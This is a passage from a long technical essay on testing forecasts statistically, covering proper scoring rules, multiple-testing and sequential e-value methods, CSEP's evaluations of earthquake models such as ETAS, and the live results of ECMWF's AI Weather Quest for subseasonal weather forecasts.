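*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that scoring only the years in which disaster struck rewards forecasters who always warn, even though those years hold most of the evidence. For the 4% hazard, a forecaster who says 99% every year has a better average log score in disaster years (0.01) than one who states the true chance (3.2), but a much worse average over all years (4.4 against 0.17). Honest forecasters face a dilemma because public attention mostly comes after a disaster. The paper gives the example of economists who gained a reputation for foresight because they had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08.

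They also ran a simulation much like the one by Gneiting and colleagues, again with one forecaster who knew the signal and another who always gave the long-run distribution. They added an "extremist", who knew the signal but added 2.5 to every forecast, or two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, only the highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
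|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist comes last on all outcomes and first on the extreme ones. The last column shows the remedy, which puts the emphasis on extremes inside the score and keeps every occasion in the test:

twCRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*)[*F*(*z*) − *H*(*z*)]² d*z*.

The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds a weight *w*(*z*) to the CRPS, set here to 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. The score ignores how a forecaster spreads probability among values below the threshold, but it penalises putting too much probability above the threshold when the outcome stays below it. It remains proper, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating the risk. *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) uses it to compare a machine-learning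 weather model with ECMWF's physical model. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for single-valued forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later provided one.

Testers can validly select cases by the forecast, because the forecast is known before the outcome. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, compared rainfall warnings only on days when at least one of two methods gave heavy rain a chance of 50% or more. A forecaster can't improve an expected proper score on such days by exaggerating, but the test leaves out heavy rain to which both methods gave a lower chance.

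Weighting a score doesn't add evidence, however. Lerch and colleagues ran tests in which only about five outcomes were expected in the extreme region. When that region lay far out in the tail, tests using the ordinary log score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests using weighted scores. This agrees with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the most powerful test between two fully specified distributions uses the ratio of the probabilities they gave to all the data. Weighting the extremes makes sense when they matter more to the user, but a tester shouldn't expect it to reduce the number of extreme outcomes needed.

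### Many tests and the winner's fall

If 20 models have no real advantage over the baseline and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly better at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same arithmetic applies to several tests of one model. According to *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, CSEP at the time rejected any forecast that failed a single test at 95% confidence. With four independent tests, a perfect forecast would fail at least one 19% of the time. The paper therefore called for a joint limit on the whole set of tests.

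The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 models would need a p-value below 0.0025. Holm's method, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods limit the chance of even one false success. When there are hundreds of tests, such as the 527 run simultaneously on ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters, a tester may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones. The tester has to count every comparison, including those left out of the final report.

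Leaderboards have the same problem even if nobody computes a p-value. Suppose 20 systems are equally good and each one's average Brier score has an independent standard error of 0.010. The leader will look about 0.019 better than it is, and on new questions it will probably no longer stand out. If the systems do differ, and their true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.010, about half of the leader's margin over the average should disappear on new questions. This can happen without the system getting worse, because it led partly by luck, which doesn't carry over.

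The cleanest check is to pick the leader on one set of questions and score it on another. Alternatively, the tester can report a model confidence set, a group of models that contains the best one with a stated probability. The group is large when there is little evidence to separate the models. It could be large for ForecastBench too, since Kevin Murphy compared four leading systems from its leaderboard and found no significant difference in overall score between any pair he tested.

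### Checking results as they arrive

Forecasters rarely wait until the end of a test to look at the scores. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the end, and each earlier look at which they might stop adds another chance of a false positive. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulation, a significance test at the 5% level on 600 forecasts gave a false positive 12% of the time when the tester could also stop after 150, 300 or 450.

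Their alternative uses e-values, which work like a bet against the baseline. For the 4% hazard, the baseline and the model have the same expected log score if the true rate is 2.89%. Below that rate, the baseline scores better. A sceptic of the baseline starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the rate is 4%. Each year with an event multiplies the capital by 0.04/0.0289, or 1.38, and each year without one multiplies it by 0.96/0.9711, or 0.989. If the baseline is at least as good as the model, each factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the sceptic can't expect to make money. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the tester checks the capital every day and stops as soon as it reaches 20.

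This bet is the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, without his lower limit for accepting the baseline. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) sets out the general connection. If the true rate is 4%, the capital takes roughly 1,500 site-years on average to reach 20. This figure isn't comparable with the 2,400, because the bet is one-sided, many cases take longer than the average, and the sceptic happened to bet using the true rate.

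Tests that allow someone to check the results at any time usually have somewhat less power. Henzi and Ziegel used both kinds of test to compare two ways of correcting ECMWF's rainfall forecasts at four European airports. The tests mostly led to the same conclusions, but for Brussels, five days ahead, the conventional p-value was 0.0002 while the e-value was 17, just short of the threshold of 20. For extreme values, Coelho found that a continuously valid method needed 1.6 to 2.6 times as many observations as a fixed-sample test given the variance in advance.

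Henzi and Ziegel's test also has a narrow null hypothesis, that the baseline is at least as good on every occasion. Rejecting it shows that the model is sometimes better, but the model can still be worse on average. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead estimate the average difference with a confidence sequence, a running interval that has a 95% probability of containing the true average at all times simultaneously. They compared win probabilities from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game on, most of the sequence lay on the side that favoured the bookmakers.

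Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) extended the method to many forecasters in *Sequential model confidence sets*. When they applied it to wind gust forecasts, some forecasting methods dropped out of the leading group and later returned. A protocol that permanently discarded early losers would have missed their return.

Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) showed in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* that e-values can also monitor calibration. This helps when errors in opposite directions cancel out over a long record. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) followed inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. A "no change" forecast with a normal distribution around it was generally well calibrated. More elaborate models of several economic series tended to be overconfident,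 especially about US inflation during the financial crisis and about euro-area inflation when prices rose sharply after the pandemic. Tests on the full record often missed such episodes.

Long lead times make monitoring harder because a forecaster places many bets before the first is settled. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, one valid method splits the bets into 12 interleaved series and averages the highest capital each has reached. That average must exceed about 135 instead of 20.

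### Failing to beat the baseline

A non-significant result means the test did not show the forecast to be better. To show that it is no better, the tester needs a narrow interval and a margin, fixed in advance, below which an advantage would be too small to matter. This margin could be a Brier score difference of 0.010, for example.

| 95% interval for the forecast's advantage | Conclusion |
|---|---|
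| 0.002 to 0.030 | Better than the baseline, though perhaps not by enough to matter |
| −0.008 to 0.028 | Undecided |
| −0.004 to 0.006 | No advantage large enough to matter |
| −0.030 to −0.002 | Worse than the baseline |

The second row is the flood forecaster's result. An interval as narrow as the one in the third row would take about 1,200 occasions.

A difference can be large without being statistically significant, as Kevin Murphy's results show. His measure, the Brier Index, is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. In a test on past questions that had market prices, his own system beat the price by 3.7 points, a significant difference. The entry based on xAI's Grok trailed the price by 4.9 points, but this larger difference was not significant, partly because the entry had answered only about half as many questions. The data don't establish that the Grok entry was worse than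 the market, but it would be wrong to describe the two as equal.

A test may also have almost no chance of telling forecasts apart. The Italian retrospective study compared the magnitudes of past earthquakes with those in each forecast. Over periods of 5 to 57 years, this test rejected none of the forecasts, whose magnitude distributions were very similar. Passing it was therefore weak evidence that a forecast was right. A protocol can guard against this by stating how many events the test needs and what the tester will report if too few occur. If the test needs 98 events and only 10 occur, the tester should usually report the result as undecided.

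## Testing earthquake forecasts

CSEP tests an earthquake forecast in two stages. It first checks whether the forecast is consistent with the earthquakes that occurred, then compares it with a reference model. The first stage can reveal a bad model, but only the second measures skill, because a vague forecast is consistent with almost any outcome.

### From a grid of rates to a score

A gridded forecast gives an expected number of earthquakes for each bin of place and magnitude. For the number test, the tester adds up these numbers and compares the total, *λ*, with the number of earthquakes that occurred. If earthquakes were independent, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of *n* earthquakes is *λⁿ*e^(−*λ*)/*n*! and the variance equals the mean. One version of ETAS, the aftershock model, forecast 678 earthquakes in California over about 11 years. Under the Poisson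 assumption, the standard deviation is √678, or about 26, and the 95% interval runs from about 627 to 729. The model failed the test because the actual count, 579, was below this interval.

But earthquakes come in bursts, so totals vary far more than a Poisson distribution allows. *High Resolution Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts for California* (Werner, Helmstetter and colleagues, 2009) reports that no Poisson forecast could capture the observed variability in retrospective tests. A second number test therefore uses the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is *λ* + *λ*²/*κ*. The tester takes *λ* from the forecast and estimates the variance from the historical catalogue. The same version of ETAS passes with this wider interval.

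For the spatial test, the tester rescales each day's forecast to the number of map cells in which earthquakes occurred, so that errors in the total don't matter. A cell with an expected number *λᵢ* has a chance e^(−*λᵢ*) of staying quiet. The forecast's log-likelihood is

*S* = Σ [*cᵢ* ln(1 − e^(−*λᵢ*)) − (1 − *cᵢ*)*λᵢ*],

where *cᵢ* is 1 for an active cell and 0 for a quiet one. A cell with twenty aftershocks counts the same as a cell with one, which keeps a single cluster from dominating the result. The tester then simulates 10,000 sets of active cells from the forecast and finds the share that score lower than the real set. A share of 5% or less is a failure for that day.

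Over many days, these shares should spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the PIT values of a calibrated forecast. Too many low shares mean the forecast put its probability in the wrong places or in too few places. Too many high shares mean it spread its probability too widely, so real earthquakes landed in its most likely cells more often than simulated ones did.

The magnitude test uses the same kind of simulation, with the forecast rescaled to the observed number of earthquakes. Most models take their magnitudes from the Gutenberg–Richter law, which gives the number of earthquakes of magnitude *m* or more as 10^(*a* − *bm*). With *b* close to 1, earthquakes become about ten times rarer for each one-unit increase in magnitude. Models that use this law will usually pass or fail the magnitude test together.

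The second stage uses the information gain described earlier, except that the tester divides by the number of active cells instead of the number of earthquakes. In the version used for California, the tester again rescales both forecasts to the number of active bins. A forecast therefore scores higher for predicting the right places and magnitudes, but not for predicting the right total.

### How ETAS works

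ETAS gives the rate of earthquakes at a time *t* and place *x* as a background rate plus a contribution from every earlier earthquake:

*λ*(*t*, *x*) = *μ* + Σ *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*, *rᵢ*, *mᵢ*),

where *tᵢ* and *mᵢ* are the time and magnitude of earthquake *i*, and *rᵢ* is its distance from *x*. *EarthquakeNPP* and Han, Mizrahi and Wiemer (2025), in *Towards a harmonized operational earthquake forecasting model for Europe*, both use a contribution with three factors:

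*g*(*t*, *r*, *m*) = *k* e^[*a*(*m* − *M*)] × e^(−*t*/*τ*)/(*t* + *c*)^(1+*ω*) × 1/(*r*² + *d* e^[*γ*(*m* − *M*)])^(1+*ρ*).

Here *M* is the smallest magnitude that the catalogue records completely, and the modeller fits the other constants to past earthquakes.

The first factor makes larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. If *a* is 2.3, this factor is ten times larger for a magnitude 6 than for a magnitude 5. The second makes the rate decay with time. When *ω* is near zero and *c* is small, the rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day. At long times, the exponential term makes the rate fall faster. The third factor makes the rate fall with distance, but more slowly around larger earthquakes, because their ruptures are longer. The model then draws each new earthquake's magnitude from the Gutenberg–Richter law.

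Every aftershock adds to the sum and can trigger aftershocks of its own. To forecast the next day, a computer generates background earthquakes, then gives each of them, and each earthquake already recorded, a random number of offspring. Those offspring get their own, and so on until no more fall within the day. The computer repeats this thousands of times and averages the counts in each bin. Even 100,000 repetitions may not produce as many earthquakes in a cell as occur. Li and colleagues call a cell "out of range" if it had more earthquakes than any of their simulations produced there.

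The constants are hard to fit because nobody can observe which earthquake triggered which. The usual algorithm starts with a guess at the constants and calculates the probability that each earthquake was a background event or was triggered by a particular earlier one. It uses these probabilities to improve the constants, and repeats the two steps until the constants stop changing.

Seismologists know that ETAS is wrong in several ways. It assumes that an earthquake can only raise the rate of others, although a large rupture also relieves stress. The standard version spreads aftershocks in circles, while real ones line up along faults. Even so, agencies in Italy, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States have adopted it for operational forecasting.

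### A map of small earthquakes wins RELM

In *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*, Turcotte, Holliday and Rundle describe the RELM test, which ran from 2006 to 2010, as the first competitive comparison of prospective earthquake forecasts. Modellers used a range of geophysical data and hypotheses to produce seventeen forecasts of Californian earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more. Only 31 target earthquakes occurred during the test.

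The best forecast was a smoothed map of earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more since 1981, made by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson. Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2013), in *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, found that it came first whether or not they counted aftershocks. The map contains no explicit model of faults or stress. It spreads each past earthquake over the surrounding area, using a smaller area where earthquakes are denser.

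The map works because large earthquakes tend to occur near small ones, as Werner and colleagues showed, and small ones are far more common. With *b* equal to 1, California has about 900 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more for each one of magnitude 4.95 or more. The larger earthquakes alone give a modeller far too few points for a detailed map.

The map was less reliable on the total number of earthquakes, forecasting too many for 2011–2015. Modellers also tried to improve it by multiplying its rates by factors from other RELM forecasts. Some of these hybrids beat the map on past data. But Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, found that they did not beat it on the 40 target earthquakes of 2011–2020. Forty earthquakes are too few to rule out a modest advantage, but the hybrids' earlier lead was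 on data their makers already had.

### Eleven years of next-day forecasts

The map that won RELM became the baseline for the much larger next-day experiment. The map gives the same rates every day, so a model that tracks aftershocks should beat it. Bayona and colleagues evaluated 27 models, which had issued 51,625 forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018. Serafini and colleagues list 25 models in their description of the archive. During that time, 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more occurred in the test region. The main results cover the 21 models that forecast earthquakes of this size.

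| Test | Models consistent with the earthquakes |
|---|---|
| Total number, allowing for clustering | 20 of 21 |
| Total number, Poisson | 2 of 21 |
| Location | 15 of 21 |
| Magnitude | 20 of 21 |

According to the published summary, about 95% of the models forecast a number of earthquakes consistent with the number observed. In the preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, the share was about one quarter. The higher figure comes from the more realistic test, but that test is also lenient, since one model overestimated the number of earthquakes by about 44% and still passed. Nine of the 21 models were within 20% of the observed total, which is perhaps more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on them.

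The location results show more clearly what went wrong in particular models. STEP, the model of short-term earthquake probabilities, concentrated its forecasts in too few cells. In the week after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010, almost no simulated set of earthquake locations scored lower than the real one. The oldest version of ETAS spread its aftershocks too widely, and 99% of simulations scored lower than the real locations. Models that adapt their smoothing to the density of earthquakes did best.

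All the available models forecast too few earthquakes for the days on which four notable sequences began. They issued their forecasts at midnight, when the data gave no sign of the coming sequences. After the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, the forecasts remained too low for two more days. Over 80% of the models matched the daily counts in the two weeks after the other sequences, but this was sometimes easy. The magnitude 6.0 Napa earthquake of 2014, for instance, triggered no aftershock large enough to count.

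The next table gives the leading model's gain over the fixed map in each period. Bayona and colleagues split the record into these periods because the set of models in the experiment changed over time.

| Period | Target earthquakes | Most informative model | Gain per active cell, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 – January 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 |
| January 2009 – September 2010 | 214 | STEP and the oldest ETAS, about equal | 5.85 |
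| September 2010 – July 2012 | 72 | Java version of STEP, in a smaller region | 2.12 |
| July – October 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81 (not significant) |
| January 2013 – July 2016 | 131 | Blend of ETAS and an adaptive smoothing model | 4.16 |
| October 2016 – August 2018 | 38 | ETAS with a background rate that changes over time | 1.91 |

The gains were largest in the periods with large aftershock sequences, when a map that never changes performs worst, so improvement in the models can be judged within a row but not from one row to the next. In the last two periods, the newer models generally beat the older ones. The worst model did worse than the fixed map in several periods, by as much as 3.96 nats per active cell in 2012.

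The Brawley swarm was a burst of earthquakes without one dominant shock. Some researchers attribute it to fluid pumping at a geothermal field. Nine target earthquakes struck on the first day, and then activity declined. Models based on aftershock decay were of little help during the swarm, and the fixed map did about as well as most of them.

These are the strongest results in earthquake forecasting, because nobody could adjust the forecasts after the earthquakes. The analysis was less strictly prospective, since the scores that count cells as active or quiet come from the 2022 paper on hybrids, which appeared four years after the last forecast. The significance tests treat daily differences as independent, although one aftershock sequence can affect many days. A gain of 4 nats is too large to be explained by these problems, but they could affect the close comparisons between versions of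 ETAS.

There is hardly any evidence on forecasts of larger earthquakes. Six models forecast only earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, and Bayona and colleagues could compare these models on seven such earthquakes between January 2013 and July 2016, and six between October 2016 and August 2018. The latter six fell in only four cells. Establishing even a twofold error in a baseline's rate takes about 100 events, by the earlier calculation.

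Including small earthquakes may again help. Models calibrated on earthquakes down to magnitude 2 scored slightly better than otherwise similar models calibrated on magnitude 3 and above, though the gains were statistically insignificant according to the supplementary material.

### Results from other regions

Italy's public forecasting system combines STEP with ETAS and a close relative of ETAS. Bayona and colleagues report that, in prospective tests over the past decade, the forecasts have agreed well overall with the observed earthquakes, with two main exceptions. In the 2012 Emilia sequence, STEP again put its probability in too few places. In the Amatrice–Norcia sequence of 2016–17, the models forecast too few earthquakes, probably because the catalogue was missing many small shocks in the first days after the largest ones. The forecasters quickly applied an empirical correction.

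In New Zealand, ETAS matched the number of earthquakes in the six months after the magnitude 7.1 Darfield earthquake of 2010, while a smoothed model of past earthquakes that did not include aftershock triggering forecast too few. After the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016, both ETAS and STEP forecast too many. Researchers have attributed part of the ETAS error to differences in how local systems calculated magnitudes.

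The global model GEAR1 combines smoothed past earthquakes with measurements of how fast the ground is deforming. It beat both of its components in prospective tests. In California, however, combinations of fixed maps have done worse than the models that went into them, so combining forecasts does not reliably improve them.

The only result for Europe so far is pseudo-prospective. Han and colleagues fitted ETAS to earthquakes up to 2015 and tested it on the following seven years. It beat both a model with constant rates and a version of ETAS fitted to global data. The versions that did best overall took the pattern of background activity from Europe's official hazard model, which includes mapped faults and centuries of historical earthquakes.

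### Neural networks against ETAS

The 2018 neural network predicted aftershock locations better than the classical criterion based on stress changes around a rupture, but Mignan and Broccardo matched its performance with a two-parameter model. Later researchers turned to neural point processes, which keep the event-by-event structure of ETAS but use a neural network to learn how past earthquakes affect the rate of new ones.

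Early tests of these models on earthquakes were weak. The Japanese benchmark described earlier left out the Tohoku sequence and assigned segments of the record alternately to training and testing, so a network could train on the aftershocks of earthquakes in the test set. The benchmark also included no comparison with a full ETAS model.

*EarthquakeNPP* made that comparison for five neural models, using Californian earthquake records split chronologically. None beat ETAS overall. Three give likelihoods, and some of these matched or slightly beat ETAS on the timing of earthquakes, but all three were worse on location. The other two generate simulated earthquakes, so the researchers could apply CSEP's tests to them for each day of the test period. The table shows the range of pass rates across five datasets.

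| Model | Days passed, number test | Days passed, spatial test |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS | 88–96% | 87–92% |
| SMASH (neural) | 69–86% | 51–85% |
| DSTPP (neural) | 0.5–88% | 6–89% |

A perfectly calibrated model would pass on about 95% of days. The neural models did relatively well in quiet periods, when ETAS assumes a constant background, and worst after large earthquakes. The likely reasons are that none of the five used the magnitudes of past earthquakes and some used only the last 20 events, while ETAS uses the whole record. The result is therefore evidence more against these designs than against neural networks in general.

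Two models from 2026 do better. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a neural network the output of ETAS as one of its inputs. The network's own memory covers only 20 earthquakes, but ETAS supplies a summary of the longer history, including magnitudes. For the Amatrice–Norcia sequence, their model forecast the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more better than either ETAS or a purely neural model, provided that its input also included smaller earthquakes. It also had the best timing scores on five *EarthquakeNPP* catalogues at the lowest magnitude cutoffs. It didn't consistently improve magnitude forecasts, and it doesn't forecast locations at all, where ETAS had its clearest lead over the earlier networks.

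Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, tested QuakeGen, a diffusion model like those used to generate images. It starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a map of earthquake counts and maximum magnitudes remains. QuakeGen matched a well-tuned ETAS model in southern California. On aftershock sequences worldwide, it beat the forecasts of the US Geological Survey (USGS), partly because it reproduced the alignment of aftershocks along faults. The USGS model is easier to beat than ETAS because it uses generic settings for each type of region and leaves out aftershocks triggered by other aftershocks.

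Neither model has yet been tested prospectively, and small errors in the comparison can matter when the margins are narrow. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), for example, the first ETAS baseline was fitted to the whole catalogue, although the test counted only earthquakes above magnitude 4.5. After this and other problems were corrected, ETAS with one added parameter for the extra variability of weekly counts passed the paper's test of the most extreme weeks.

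How much a better model could still gain is unknown. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) divides the total predictability of earthquakes into the part that ETAS captures, the part that a new model adds and the part still missing:

*H*_random − *H*_true = (*H*_random − *L*_ETAS) + (*L*_ETAS − *L*_new) + (*L*_new − *H*_true).

Each *L* is a model's expected log score, *H*_random is the entropy of completely random earthquakes, and *H*_true is the entropy of the real process. Testers can estimate the middle term from the two models' scores, but they can't calculate the last term without knowing the true process. A small gain over ETAS could therefore mean either that the new model is poor or that little predictability remains.

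### The largest earthquakes

A common objection to ETAS, made by Schoenberg and Schorlemmer, is that most versions barely beat a constant rate at forecasting the largest earthquakes. This is partly because standard ETAS gives every new earthquake the same chance of growing large, wherever it starts, so the forecast for large earthquakes is a scaled-down copy of the forecast for small ones.

If *b* is 1, about one in 1,100 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more reaches magnitude 7. At California's average rate during the next-day experiment, the chance of a magnitude 7 on any day was about 1 in 7,600. If ETAS forecasts five earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more for the day after a strong shock, the chance is about 34 times higher, but at about 1 in 220, a magnitude 7 is still very unlikely that day.

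One reply is that such numbers may be the best anyone can honestly give, and that a 34-fold rise matters to people who can take cheap precautions. Large earthquakes also sometimes follow other large ones. The magnitude 6.2 earthquake that devastated Christchurch struck in the six months after Darfield, when ETAS matched the number of earthquakes. A forecast without aftershock triggering would have missed the heightened danger, though this doesn't mean that ETAS had singled out Christchurch.

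UCERF3-ETAS adds two things that ETAS lacks: a long-term model of California's faults, and elastic rebound, the idea that a fault that has recently slipped needs time to build up strain again. It therefore makes a large earthquake more likely near a fault that could produce one. Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026), in *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, simulated 100,000 earthquake catalogues for each day from August 2008 to August 2018 and compared these forecasts with 17,655 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. The forecast number of earthquakes was generally consistent with the observed number, including during the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence, though swarms were harder to forecast. The model also had a positive information gain over the archived CSEP models in most periods, but during swarms the gain fell to zero or below against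 models that learn the pattern of triggering from the data without a fixed formula.

Only the CSEP models in that comparison were tested prospectively. They issued their forecasts in real time, some with parameters based on data that ended in 1984. UCERF3-ETAS appeared in 2017, when most of the test decade had passed, and its forecasts were generated later still. Each simulation used only earthquakes from before the day it forecast, so the 2026 abstract calls the evaluation pseudo-prospective. An earlier poster, *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* (Serafini, Werner and colleagues, 2025), calls it retrospective. Some of UCERF3-ETAS's lead may therefore come from hindsight or newer data.

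The result also does not settle the objection, because almost all of the 17,655 earthquakes were small. The evaluation found that the places where the model expected large earthquakes were consistent with observed seismicity, but a decade contains too few large earthquakes to show whether including faults and elastic rebound improves the forecast. At the average rate of 2007–2018, California would take about 2,000 years to produce 100 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. To get an answer sooner, seismologists will have to pool earthquakes from many regions and assume that faults behave similarly in all of them.

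## Testing weather and hurricane forecasts made by machine learning

Weather forecasters collect more outcomes in one season than seismologists do in decades. They can therefore test new machine-learning models, which learn from records of past weather, against both simple baselines and the physics-based models that weather services have refined since the 1950s. How well either kind of model performs against a simple baseline depends mainly on how far ahead it forecasts.

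### Why three weeks is harder than three days

The weather a few days ahead depends mostly on the present state of the atmosphere. Climatology doesn't use that state, and persistence leaves today's weather where it is. A model that can predict how today's weather systems will move therefore has a large advantage over both.

This advantage doesn't last. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, write that information about the atmosphere's starting state decays within about two to three weeks. After that, predictability comes from slower influences, such as sea temperatures, soil moisture and the Madden–Julian Oscillation, which help only at some times and places.

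When climatology is close to the best possible forecast, even an excellent forecaster gets a low skill score. Suppose a forecaster knows whether each coming week leans warm or cold. In warm-leaning weeks, the true chances of five temperature categories, from coldest to warmest, are 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28%. In cold-leaning weeks, which are equally common, the order is reversed. If the forecaster states these chances exactly, the expected ranked probability score is 0.758, compared with 0.800 for always giving each category 20%, so the skill score is only 0.05.

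Because the possible gain over climatology is so small, minor faults, such as running too few simulations, can push a forecast below it. Forecasters usually run a model many times from slightly different starting states and use the share of runs in each category as its probability. If the probabilities would be calibrated with unlimited runs, using *M* runs multiplies the expected score by 1 + 1/*M*. A model with a true skill of 0.05 would then have an expected measured skill of −0.045 with 10 runs and +0.031 with 50. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Weather Quest*, found that only two of six physics-based models consistently beat climatology three and four weeks ahead in 2024–25. After they adjusted for the number of runs, two more beat it for temperature and pressure.

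A model's forecasts also become biased, because its small errors add up with each step and its weather drifts away from the real climate. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) scored ECMWF's physics-based model on weather from 2016 to 2024. Its raw temperature and pressure forecasts did worse than climatology. ECMWF's usual correction, which compares each forecast with the model's own forecasts for past years, raised their skill to between 0.06 and 0.11.

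### The AI Weather Quest

The live phase of ECMWF's AI Weather Quest began in August 2025. Every Thursday, teams submit worldwide forecasts of temperature, pressure and rainfall for days 19–25 and 26–32. They give a probability for each of five categories that are equally likely under climatology, and ECMWF scores the forecasts against that baseline. A team appears in the results for a 13-week period only if it submits every week with the same model.

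The test is fully prospective, but its outcome data may favour models built like ECMWF's, as Talib and colleagues acknowledge. The data come from ERA5T, ECMWF's reconstruction of recent weather, which combines observations with a version of ECMWF's own model.

In the first six months of the AI Weather Quest, 42 teams entered 74 models. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Weather Quest* that five models beat climatology at both lead times in autumn 2025 and seven did in winter. They took this, along with better scores among lower-ranked teams, as a sign that teams were improving their systems. But the number of entries eligible for full scoring also rose from 13 to 18 (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026, *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*), so the share that beat climatology barely changed, from 38% to 39%.

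ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports separately on the models that took part in at least 80% of weeks. The number of these with positive skill stayed fairly stable, and much of the overall increase in models with positive skill came from new entrants. Skill was also especially high during the El Niño–Southern Oscillation event and recent heatwaves, possibly because the weather was easier to forecast in those weeks.

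#### What the leader did

MicroDuet, from researchers at Microsoft and several universities, led consistently in autumn and winter. It starts with ECMWF's physics-based forecast and corrects it in two ways. One method uses past errors to determine how much to adjust each category's probability for a given place and time of year. The other blends the forecast with recent weather and climatology. The team averages the two corrected forecasts. It then repeats these steps on a version of the ECMWF forecast that a neural network has already adjusted, and combines the results.

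MicroDuet thus includes versions of the simple baselines. In Guan and colleagues' tests on past weather, the blending method alone significantly beat ECMWF's corrected forecast for five of the six combinations of variable and lead time. These tests were pseudo-prospective, and the researchers retrained the method each day on only the data available by that day.

The live results are stronger evidence. In autumn, MicroDuet came first for every variable at both lead times. Its rainfall skill was only 0.06–0.07, but the corrected models from all six national and international forecasting centres in the comparison did worse than climatology. Over the two seasons, MicroDuet significantly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model on all variables. The significance test assumes that the 26 weeks are independent, which is doubtful when a slowly changing influence such as El Niño affects many of them.

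Two ECMWF scientists involved in the competition, including the lead author on its results, also co-wrote the MicroDuet paper. But outsiders can check the scores because ECMWF publishes the forecasts and the scoring code.

#### A one-person entry

In winter, a much simpler method called LPM came second at three weeks and third at four. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China built it without training a model. LPM turns ECMWF's simulations into category probabilities twice, once using category boundaries from the model's own past forecasts and once using boundaries from observed weather, and then blends the two. For temperature and pressure, it also subtracts the average error of the last few weeks. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* gives the skill scores for LPM and ECMWF's physics-based model:

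| Variable | LPM, week 3 | ECMWF, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | ECMWF, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Rainfall | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.046 | −0.005 |

LPM was better for temperature and rainfall and worse for pressure. Peng described it as "Not SOTA But new baseline" (SOTA means state of the art), and using it as a baseline is sensible. Anyone with access to ECMWF's forecasts can apply a correction this simple, so an elaborate model that beats climatology but loses to LPM hasn't yet justified its complexity. This result covers only one season, and LPM's advantage might not hold in another.

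#### Models without a physics forecast

Models that learn entirely from past weather have done less well against the best existing system. Talib and colleagues found that the best of these models significantly outperformed ECMWF's physics-based model only for rainfall. The same was true of hybrid systems, which combine physics-based forecasts and past observations in one machine-learning model.

ECMWF enters its own learned models, including a version of AIFS-SUBS that moves forward a day at a time instead of six hours, so errors have fewer steps in which to build up. Over 29 weeks of live forecasts, its average skill was slightly higher than the physics-based model's, but the two were statistically comparable. The physics-based model was better for temperature. AIFS-SUBS uses about 200 times less energy per forecast, although part of the saving comes from its much coarser grid. If the two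 models are equally skilful, using less energy is still an advantage because ECMWF could run many more simulations.

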